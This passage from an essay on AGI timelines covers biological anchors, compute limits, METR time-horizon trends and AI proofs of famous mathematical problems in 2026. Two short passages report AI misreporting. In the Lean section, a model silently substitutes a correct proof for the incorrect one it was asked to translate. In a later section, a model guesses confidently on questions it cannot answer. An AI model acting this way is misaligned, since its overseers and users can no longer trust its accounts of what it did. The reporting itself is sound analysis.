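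Cotra's spreadsheet gives a later forecast when it uses figures from the median superforecaster in a 2022 tournament. With those figures, the chance that the necessary training run is affordable by 2050 is 20%, compared with about 46% with her own. Because the model's median can be 2030 or well after 2050 depending on who chooses the inputs, it is more useful for showing which inputs matter than as evidence for any particular date.

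The choice of anchors has mattered less. David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, was most critical of its "ecumenical" approach, in which Cotra gave some weight to every anchor, including ones she found implausible (*Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*). But the high and low anchors largely cancel out, and Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would barely change the estimates.

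### Whether computation becomes ability

The model gives the year when somebody could afford a training run. Forecasting AGI from that also requires assuming that known methods, run at that scale with suitable data, will produce general ability. Cotra stated this premise openly. She gave about an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount or less would be enough with 2020 methods, and about a 90% chance for the evolution amount or less.

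Her case for the 90% was that neural networks had already learned to recognize objects and control movement with far less computation than evolution used to produce those abilities. By her estimate, training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took less computation than animal brains collectively perform in one second. Evolution was also wasteful, because an animal's survival depends heavily on luck and is therefore a much noisier test of how well its brain works than one an engineer could design.

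The case for the 80% was weaker. Simple training methods had produced fluent language when scaled up, and she saw no strong reason why they should stop working. She accepted that no model could yet learn complicated new skills as quickly as people can. But by her comparison, the models of 2020 were only somewhat more capable than bees and less capable than mice, so they might have been too small. She could see someone putting the figure near one-third, but not much lower.

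The difference between those two figures matters for AGI by 2036. Even on the faster trend, effective compute reaches the long-horizon median only in 2035, so the evolution anchor adds little probability before then. Someone who gives the premise one chance in three can't get a probability much above that from this model. For that person, AGI soon is possible but not probable, and more or cheaper computation alone can't change that.

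Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method. He distrusted the anchors and expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, as the invention of the airplane changed what engineers could build between 1900 and 1920. Because people would be looking hard for such an approach, he expected AGI well before 2050. According to Astral Codex Ten, no new paradigm on that scale had appeared by early 2026, and progress had mostly followed the scaling trends. It still calls his argument for earlier dates sound, because AGI could come from either existing methods or new ones.

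Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepted most of the weaknesses people had pointed out but still found the method useful. If enough computation would eventually produce transformative AI by brute force, a cleverer method could only bring the date forward, so the calculation gives something like a latest date. But this defense also relies on the premise that brute force would work.

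According to 80,000 Hours (2025), a career-advice group, some skeptics think scaling has greatly improved AI mainly at tasks that are clearly defined and easy to check, such as software engineering. A model may diagnose a patient accurately but be unable to guide that patient through six months of treatment, responding as things change. In Cotra's terms, the skeptics are claiming that the important abilities can be learned only through long-horizon training. If they are right, the requirement is nearer 10³⁸ than 10³¹, and even the faster trend won't meet it until the mid-2030s.

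Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder argument from the same inputs in *Situational Awareness* (2024), writing that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He estimated that computation and algorithms were each adding about half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute was growing roughly tenfold a year. Further gains came from what he called "unhobbling", such as giving a chatbot tools and time to think. He argued that these inputs had taken AI from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and that four more years would bring another jump of the same size, to a model that could do the work of an AI researcher.

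The inputs have grown about as fast as he said. To forecast AGI from that growth, we must also assume that equal increases in the inputs produce equal jumps in ability, and that the next jump will be large enough to reach AGI. Scaling laws, which relate computation to performance, mainly predict how well a model will predict text, not at what point it will be able to run a research project. Comparing models to students of different ages doesn't help much, because GPT-4 knew far more than any high-schooler yet couldn't do many jobs that a high-schooler could learn in a week. Even if the inputs keep growing exactly as he projected, AGI could still arrive many years after 2027.

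Aschenbrenner's phrase "strikingly plausible" could reasonably describe, say, a 20% chance of AGI by 2027. To forecast that AGI will probably arrive by then, he would have needed a way to convert inputs into ability, which he didn't have. Cotra did try to estimate that conversion, and her estimate spanned 13 orders of magnitude.

### How long scaling can continue

Effective compute can't grow tenfold a year forever. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined limits from power, chips, data and the time needed to move information across a very large cluster. It concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chips as the tightest limits. On the faster trend, reaching the medium-horizon requirement in 2032 takes a run of about that size, with better algorithms supplying the rest. If algorithmic gains had stopped at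 Cotra's 1,000-fold limit, the run would need to be 150 times larger.

In 2025, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, used limits like these in arguing that AGI could arrive by 2030. He expected the main causes of progress to last until at least 2028: larger models, training that teaches models to reason, more time to think about each problem, and better software for turning chatbots into agents. Extrapolating from tests, he thought AI might be able to complete projects of several weeks by then.

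A training run in 2028 might cost $10 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford, but each tenfold increase after that would be much harder. The next would take hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and the one after that trillions. AI chips were on course to use about 4% of American electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need 40%. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all the leading AI chips, could make perhaps five times as many without much trouble, but fifty times as many would be very hard. Data was a less certain limit, since models can generate some of their own training material by solving problems with checkable answers. Researchers would also run short, because each improvement to the algorithms is harder to find than the last.

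Todd concluded that AI would either become able to speed up its own development by about 2030 or start to improve much more slowly. He thought these outcomes were roughly equally likely, though his estimate for the first varied between 30% and 80% from day to day. The first outcome is less demanding than AGI, which he said might take longer if it means AI that does almost all remote work more cheaply than people. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) similarly forecasts that the growth of computation will start to slow around 2029.

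Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is still faster than the roughly 1.9-fold a year that Cotra's assumed prices and budgets imply for the largest training run after 2025.

Total capacity has recently grown faster than sales, largely because newer chips suit the work better. Epoch's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and Epoch expects this growth to slow. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold while the largest training runs grow 3.6-fold, each run will have to last longer or use a larger share of the world's chips. Companies can do that for a few years, but they also need chips to run experiments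 and serve customers.

Power is closer to the limit that Epoch described in 2024. Epoch estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 gigawatts. In September 2026, its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put the largest operating site, Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts. To do such a run by 2030, a company would need a site with about six times that capacity, or several linked sites.

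A slowdown around 2030 would concentrate the chance of AGI in the years before it. Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in effective compute has a 10% chance of producing AGI if the earlier ones haven't. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2036, the chance of AGI by then is 66%. If growth instead falls to 1.5-fold a year after 2030, the chance is 35% by the end of 2030 and only 42% by the end of 2036, because the yearly chance falls from about 10% to about 2%.

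Cotra's 2022 estimates had a similar shape but a later peak. They implied an almost 4% chance of transformative AI each year in the late 2030s, falling to 1% a year in the 2040s, because she thought the boom in spending couldn't last without it. Some readers found the drop too steep. Cotra wasn't sure that the shape was a mistake, but one reader replied that uncertainty about when growth would slow should make the drop more gradual. That argument applies to 2030 too, because a recession or a war over Taiwan could bring the slowdown forward, while enough revenue from AI could pay for several more years of growth.

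The limits can't make AGI by 2030 probable, though people sometimes use them to argue that AGI will come either now or much later. They only change how the probability is spread over time, and by themselves they lower the total probability of AGI by 2036. That total depends much more on how likely each increase in computation is to produce AGI. If a tenfold increase had a 15% chance of producing it instead of 10%, AGI by 2036 would be probable even with the slowdown, at 57%. With a 5% chance, it would be improbable even without the slowdown, at 41%. We can't determine which chance is right by measuring chips and power.

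## METR's time-horizon trend and what its extrapolation shows

Cotra could measure how fast computation was growing, but she had to guess how much of it would produce general ability. METR measures ability more directly. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then uses those times to measure how long a task an AI can handle. That length is the AI's time horizon, and METR's chart of it has become one of the most cited pieces of evidence for short timelines. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that the tasks cover only programming and AI research, so the chart does not show that either AGI or disaster is close. Technology optimists use it to argue for the first, and people worried about AI safety use it to argue for the second.

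### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks that take a person from a second to 30 hours. One of the shortest is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script. One that takes about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. A computer scores every task.

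METR recruited professionals with about five years' experience and timed more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours average two hours. Where METR had no successful attempt to go on, researchers estimated the length. Each AI then tried each task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve to its results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

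Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. An AI with a horizon of two hours and a β of 1 has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task, an 80% chance for a 30-minute task and a 20% chance for an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes. The models that Kwa and colleagues tested had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

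The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people; AIs usually finish them several times faster. An AI with that horizon has an even chance of success on average across two-hour tasks, but its chance varies from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

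### The trend from 2019 to November 2026

The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that it had doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). They extended this trend and projected that the horizon would reach one work-month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

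In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set to 228 tasks and found faster growth. The horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old tasks. Since 2024, it had doubled every 89 days. Part of the change came from METR's new estimates for models it had already measured. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR acknowledged that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes.

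That same month, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon that would be measured by the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave an 80% chance that it would be less than about 40. In March she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because METR had already put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In May it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Continuing the seven-month trend from o3 would have given only about six hours by then.

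By this point METR was running out of sufficiently long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing The Decoder, gives a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview's time horizon and notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. Of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, METR had measured times for only five and estimates for the other 26. Cost is part of the reason, since timing four people on a one-month task takes four months of paid work.

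METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new task set has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. A work week is about 40 hours, the length Cotra had given models only a 20% chance of passing. At that pace, the one-month horizon would arrive in mid-2027, a year before the earliest date in the 2025 projection.

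### From 16 hours to ten years of work

If the horizon was 16 hours in May 2026, a work-year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings away. Seven doublings would take about two years at 105 days each, which is close to the recent pace, or about four years at seven months each. Reaching ten work-years would take another 3.3 doublings, adding about one year at the faster pace or two at the slower one. The trend would therefore reach these two horizons between spring 2028 and spring 2032, well before the end of 2036.

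Errors in the starting point barely change the extrapolated dates. METR (2026), in a research note from March, found that other reasonable curves cut recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. With some curves, better performance can even lower the estimate. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to fit a few failures on easy tasks. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut the estimate to about seven hours. But halving the horizon delays each date by only one doubling time, which is seven months at most.

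The doubling time matters far more because the projected wait is proportional to it, and it seems fairly solid for the existing tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed attempts and uncertain human times. Individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The check couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the trend.

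The horizon would reach one work-year by the end of 2036 unless doublings took more than 18 months on average, and ten work-years unless they took more than a year. Someone who accepts this arithmetic can still doubt that AGI will arrive by then, because the trend might slow drastically, software tasks might be a poor guide to other work, succeeding half the time might not be good enough, or a horizon of several years might not amount to AGI.

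### Which curve to continue

METR chose an exponential because it fits the horizons from 2019 to 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejected an S-shaped curve because the growth showed no sign of slowing. But the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so the fit is weak evidence about when the growth will slow. The table starts from an assumed horizon of 16 hours in May 2026 and shows how many years it would take to reach longer horizons if each doubling took a fixed percentage more or less time than the one before.

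| Each doubling takes | One work-year, first doubling 105 days | One work-year, first doubling 7 months | Ten work-years, first doubling 105 days | Ten work-years, first doubling 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| The same time | 2.0 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 10% more time | 2.7 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 9.7 |
| 20% more time | 3.7 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 16.1 |

Only the slowest case for ten work-years falls after 2036, but the range for that horizon is enormous, from 2028 to 2042.

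The timelines model behind *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, used curves that grow faster than an exponential. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. The doublings together then take 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times as long as the first one, after which the horizon is infinite. If the first doubling takes 105 days, that happens in less than three years.

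In 2025 the blogger titotal argued that the model came with little justification for this shape, fitted the historical data badly, and gave a forecast that hardly depended on how capable AI was at the start. The last point holds for the curve in the table's first row. If the horizon in May 2026 had been 16 seconds instead of 16 hours, that curve would still reach one work-year in 2.5 years instead of 1.5. Lowering the starting ability by a factor of 3,600 delays the forecast by only a year, so the forecast is mostly a result of the chosen curve.

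Lifland, one of the model's authors, accepted some of the corrections and revised the model, but still thought growth faster than exponential was plausible. Someone who can manage a one-year project may need few new skills to manage a two-year one. And if AGI can match people at tasks of any length, it has no finite horizon, so at some point the horizon must grow faster than any exponential. AI that speeds up its own development could have the same effect. These are decent reasons to include such curves in a forecast. But the argument from AGI's infinite horizon assumes that AGI arrives, so we can't use it to estimate when.

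The measurements so far are closer to a plain exponential than to anything faster. In the comments on tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, a reader noted that the faster-than-exponential line on the *AI 2027* graph reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Even Opus 4.6, released the following February, had one of only a little over an hour. If every doubling since the start of 2024 had taken 10% less time than the last, doublings would now take about a third as long as they did then. METR's estimates of the doubling time, 89 days in January and about 110 in November, show nothing close to that drop, though they come from different sets of tasks.

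There are also reasons to expect the horizon trend to slow. Companies have recently devoted a much larger share of their computation to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and that share can't keep rising once it is large. Effective compute may also grow more slowly after about 2030. If the horizon doubles every 105 days, it would pass ten work-years before then, but if it doubles every seven months, most of the last few doublings needed to get there would have to come during the slowdown. Growth in effective compute also drives part of the horizon trend, so a forecaster who counts both trends in full counts some evidence twice.

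### Whether each doubling is an equal step

An exponential trend on METR's chart means that the length of tasks AIs can do grows by the same multiple in each equal period of time. This represents steady progress in ability only if each doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's 228 tasks and results from 26 AIs. They used which AIs could do each task to estimate how hard it was for AIs, and compared this with how long it took people.

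Task difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. This mostly affects the estimates for GPT-4-era models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each AI's ability without converting it into human time, the results almost matched METR's chart.

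Their finding matters more for the part of the curve that nobody has measured. The longest task in their data takes 30 hours, less than one doubling above 16 hours. The other six doublings to a work-year lie beyond it, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will rise at the same rate there. If it rose more slowly, the horizon would grow quickly without much improvement in ability, and if it rose faster, the horizon would grow slowly even as ability kept improving. If each doubling beyond 30 hours were twice as hard as the earlier ones, and so took twice as long, the horizon would reach a work-year in 3.7 years at the faster pace and 7.6 at the slower one. METR's new, longer tasks should help to settle this, but only if researchers can get good measurements of how long they take people.

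Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the problem affects every measure of AI ability. A degree Celsius is always the same amount of heating, but no known scale has a unit that always represents the same amount of capability. If so, a straight line on a chart can't by itself show that AI is a fixed distance from AGI.

### How far software tasks stand for other work

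METR lists several reasons why an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do any eight hours of work. One is that the people it timed came to each task without context, like new hires or freelancers. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the maintainers of METR's own code on a small set of real issues, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The AIs performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. At that ratio, a task measured at 16 hours might take an employee who knows the code one to three hours.

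The tasks are also tidier than most work. METR rated them on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the situation changes while someone works on the task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and that none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues found that AIs did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves. This suggests that messiness delays AI progress rather than blocking it permanently, although even the messier half of these tasks was fairly tidy.

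METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons themselves differed widely, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. AGI has to do nearly all cognitive work, so the fields with shorter horizons determine when it arrives. A field whose horizon is 1,000 times shorter than software's needs ten more doublings to reach the same length. It would reach a one-year horizon in about 2031 if horizons double every 105 days, or 2036 if they double every seven months.

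The time-horizon measure barely works in fields where the time a task takes people is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Nguyen and Fithian describe two examples: METR's own tests of video understanding and a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues of a wide range of labor-market tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives a reason: some tasks that take people moments, such as simple spatial reasoning, are hard for AI, while others that would take people ages are easy for it. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) notes that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects when its time horizon on software tasks was already many hours long.

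METR's November update tested some of the missing abilities. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer, but is much harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, who has argued that AI is a "normal technology", welcomed the new tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

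This is probably the best evidence against treating the software trend as a trend in general ability. But a low score at one point in time doesn't show how fast scores are rising. Models were also weak at software in 2019, when they couldn't do tasks longer than a few seconds.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives some early evidence on the rate. He compared METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how AI performed on their own staff's research work. He estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. At 80% reliability, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. He puts OpenAI's internal horizon at only about 12 minutes.

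A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so it would delay each date by a year and a half to three years if real work improved as fast as the benchmark. Naam says real work is improving more slowly. OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict. To get from 12 minutes to a work-year by the end of 2036, the horizon would have to double about every nine months. Slower growth would push that milestone past 2036, which is a more serious problem for the extrapolation than the delay from a low starting point.

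However, four months is a short time to measure a trend, and an 80% horizon on real work can be misleadingly low. Suppose 15% of what staff ask for is impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. An AI would then have to succeed at 94% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall. Naam responds to this objection and others, including the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the two companies that published data.

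### Whether half the time is enough

A 50% success rate may be good enough when the result is easy to check. A programmer can run an AI several times and keep the version that passes the tests. This helps only with tasks that the AI sometimes gets right, and GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon. For work that is hard to check, such as a legal opinion or the design of a clinical trial, an employer would want reliability much closer to a good professional's.

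The 80% horizon has grown at almost the same rate as the 50% horizon, doubling every 204 days in the 2025 data. It is four to six times shorter, so it reaches any given length two or three doublings later. METR can't yet measure a 99% horizon, because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short. If the curve described earlier held up to 99% with a β of 1, the 99% horizon would be 1/99 of the 50% horizon, or about ten minutes for a model with a 16-hour horizon. The 99% horizon would then reach a full work-year in 2030 at the faster pace and 2034 at the slower one.

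That estimate is optimistic because the curve doesn't allow for occasional failures at tasks that should be trivial, which METR's March note found in models. A model that fails at 2% of even the easiest tasks has no 99% horizon, however long its 50% horizon becomes. But people make mistakes too, and they catch many of them before anyone else notices. An AI that checks its work as well as a careful professional could do most jobs even if its first attempts succeeded less than 99% of the time.

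### Which horizon would be AGI

No horizon on METR's chart marks AGI. People often use a work-year as the threshold because an AI that could finish year-long projects would seem able to hold down a job. But METR counts something as a long task only if it can't easily be split into separate pieces, so a thousand one-hour math problems are still one-hour tasks. Much of a bookkeeper's year consists of short tasks in this sense, so an AI with a one-week horizon might be able to do that job if it could also remember the clients and notice when something looked odd.

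For other work, even ten years might not be enough. An AI with a horizon of 20,000 hours on well-specified software tasks would probably transform the software industry, but it might still be worse than a junior manager at settling a dispute between two departments. With that shortfall, it would not be AGI as defined here. It could still lead to AGI if it automated enough AI research to develop the missing abilities, but that claim needs its own evidence.

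If AGI by 2036 required all four premises to hold, each would need a probability of about 84%, given the others, for AGI by then to be 50% likely. The trend can slow considerably and still reach a work-year by then, so 84% is reasonable for the first premise. That figure is harder to justify for the premise that progress on software carries over to nearly all other cognitive work, because the evidence comes mostly from tests that are tidier than the work itself.

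## The mathematics results of 2026 and the problem of generalizing from success

Outside software, AI has advanced most in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) calls it the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved. By early December, AI had settled four of the best-known open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. If success at hard mathematics is a good guide to other cognitive work, these results are strong evidence for AGI by 2036. But AI researchers made a similar inference from theorem-proving programs in the 1950s, and they were wrong by decades.

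### Four famous problems in three months

All four results have proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or an AI writes every definition and step as code, and a small program checks that each step follows from the ones before, whether or not anyone understands the argument.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could "blow up", or break down after a finite time. On September 8, OpenAI published a proof that it can. *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model produced the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents took 88 hours,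 and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to write and check the Lean version. OpenAI had set its agents to work on every open Millennium Prize Problem, each of which carries a $1 million prize, and announced a solution to only this one. Willison calculates that the text the agents produced would have cost about $15 million at Astra's public price.

It is hard to say how much humans contributed to this proof. Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumor that turned out to be about them, so it had some reason to think the problem was within reach. OpenAI said its researchers and agents never saw the pair's work, but that it couldn't rule out that data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its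 models. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge published a stronger result, again with heavy use of AI.

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns large networks in which every point must get one of several colors, and every link has a rule by which the color of one point determines the color of the other. The conjecture holds that it can be extremely hard even to tell a network where nearly all the rules can be satisfied from one where almost none can. If so, the standard approximate methods for many optimization problems are already about as good as any efficient method can be. On October 6, OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture from another unreleased model, together with hundreds of other results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that most of them came from a single prompt. People therefore contributed to finding the proofs mostly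 by choosing the questions.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he released on November 20, involved much more human guidance. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a formula for roughly how many there are below any given number. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, puts a tight limit on how far off the formula can be. Alpöge spent months working with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

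His proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and no paper explains it. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several independent programs checked every step. Two of those programs have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

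In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. As GeekRadar reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the model constructed "exotic" spheres, four-dimensional spaces that match the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. The main result has a proof in Lean.

### What the results refute

It now looks untenable to call language models "stochastic parrots" that can only recombine what they have read, as some skeptics have. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, read OpenAI's proof the night it came out. In messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, unlike either of the codes specialists would have expected. She thought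 there was a lot to learn from it.

The Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages when written out in ordinary mathematical prose, and Lean would have rejected it if any step in the part that leads to the theorem had been invalid. The proof is a counterexample to another common claim, that small errors would build up and ruin any long chain of reasoning.

The evidence for new ideas is weaker in some of the other cases. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Buckmaster and Alpöge's Navier–Stokes proof follows one of the routes mathematicians had expected to work, which is to build an approximate solution numerically and then show that an exact one lies nearby. Alpöge supplied much of the direction for the Riemann proof. The October results are better evidence of what AI can do without an expert's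 guidance.

Some philosophers question whether AI has solved these problems. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish between a logical proof, which a machine can check, and an intelligible one, which gives mathematicians ideas they can use elsewhere. Proofs used to be both, because nobody could produce an enormous logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true. De Toffoli and Duede argue that OpenAI has provided an answer to the Navier–Stokes question but perhaps not yet a solution. They add that mathematicians also develop concepts, choose questions and teach.

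In October, OpenAI's model was far better at finding proofs than at explaining them. Moshkovitz could not read the Unique Games paper without help from another AI, and complained that it cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied. A human mathematician who wrote like that would have trouble getting a paper published, however good the theorem. This weakness doesn't make the proofs less of an achievement, but it matters for AGI, which would have to do nearly all of a mathematician's job.

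### Work that a computer can't check

As with software, automatic checking helps both in training a model and in picking out one success from many failures. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. With 10,000 independent attempts, there is an over 99.99% chance that at least one is right, and checking them in Lean will identify it. Without a checker, the user has 10,000 plausible arguments, of which about ten are right, and no quick way to tell which.

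Most work is like the second case. Nobody can run a program to find out whether a company's strategy is sound or whether a teacher has explained fractions well. Even in the October release, quality was lower where the work hadn't been checked. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, counted 722 papers, about 42% of which had Lean proofs in the first few days. OpenAI quickly withdrew three papers because of a misplaced minus sign. Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, said several papers in his field were too vague for him even to identify a specific mistake.

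After Lean has checked a proof, someone still has to read the formal statement and confirm that it matches the result stated in the paper. Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, told Quanta that some of OpenAI's formal proofs seemed to establish less than the papers claimed.

Lean also can't check whether the written argument is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave Astra an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to translate this proof into Lean, Astra replaced it with a correct one without saying so, and Lean accepted it. Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes release, including an estimate that requires four extra derivatives in the paper but five in the Lean code.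 They conclude that the Lean proof can't show that the written proof is right, though they don't say that the written proof is wrong.

The best models do much worse on some everyday tests of judgment. FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them, which depends on whether the code runs, is clear and fits the rest of the project. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Models have also had little success so far with open-ended AI research.

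Another weakness is failing to admit ignorance. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions that it couldn't answer correctly. Graders can easily catch these guesses with an answer key, but in ordinary use there is no key, and a confident wrong answer looks just like a right one. In a contract or a diagnosis, the harm from one such guess can outweigh the benefit of many correct answers.

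These weaknesses may not last. In October, Artificial Analysis measured this guessing rate at only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so a high rate seems to result more from how a company trains its model than from a limit of the technology. AI can also find faults in arguments that nobody has formalized. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of a rival proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres notes that within about eight hours, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it. If models become good judges of informal work, companies can use those judgments in training, and the gap between checkable and uncheckable tasks should narrow, though how fast is an open question.

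### The predictions of 1956 to 1973

Proving theorems was one of the first things AI did well. In 1956, the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's work on the foundations of mathematics. One of the program's proofs was neater than Russell and Whitehead's. At IBM, Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that improved with practice until it could beat him.

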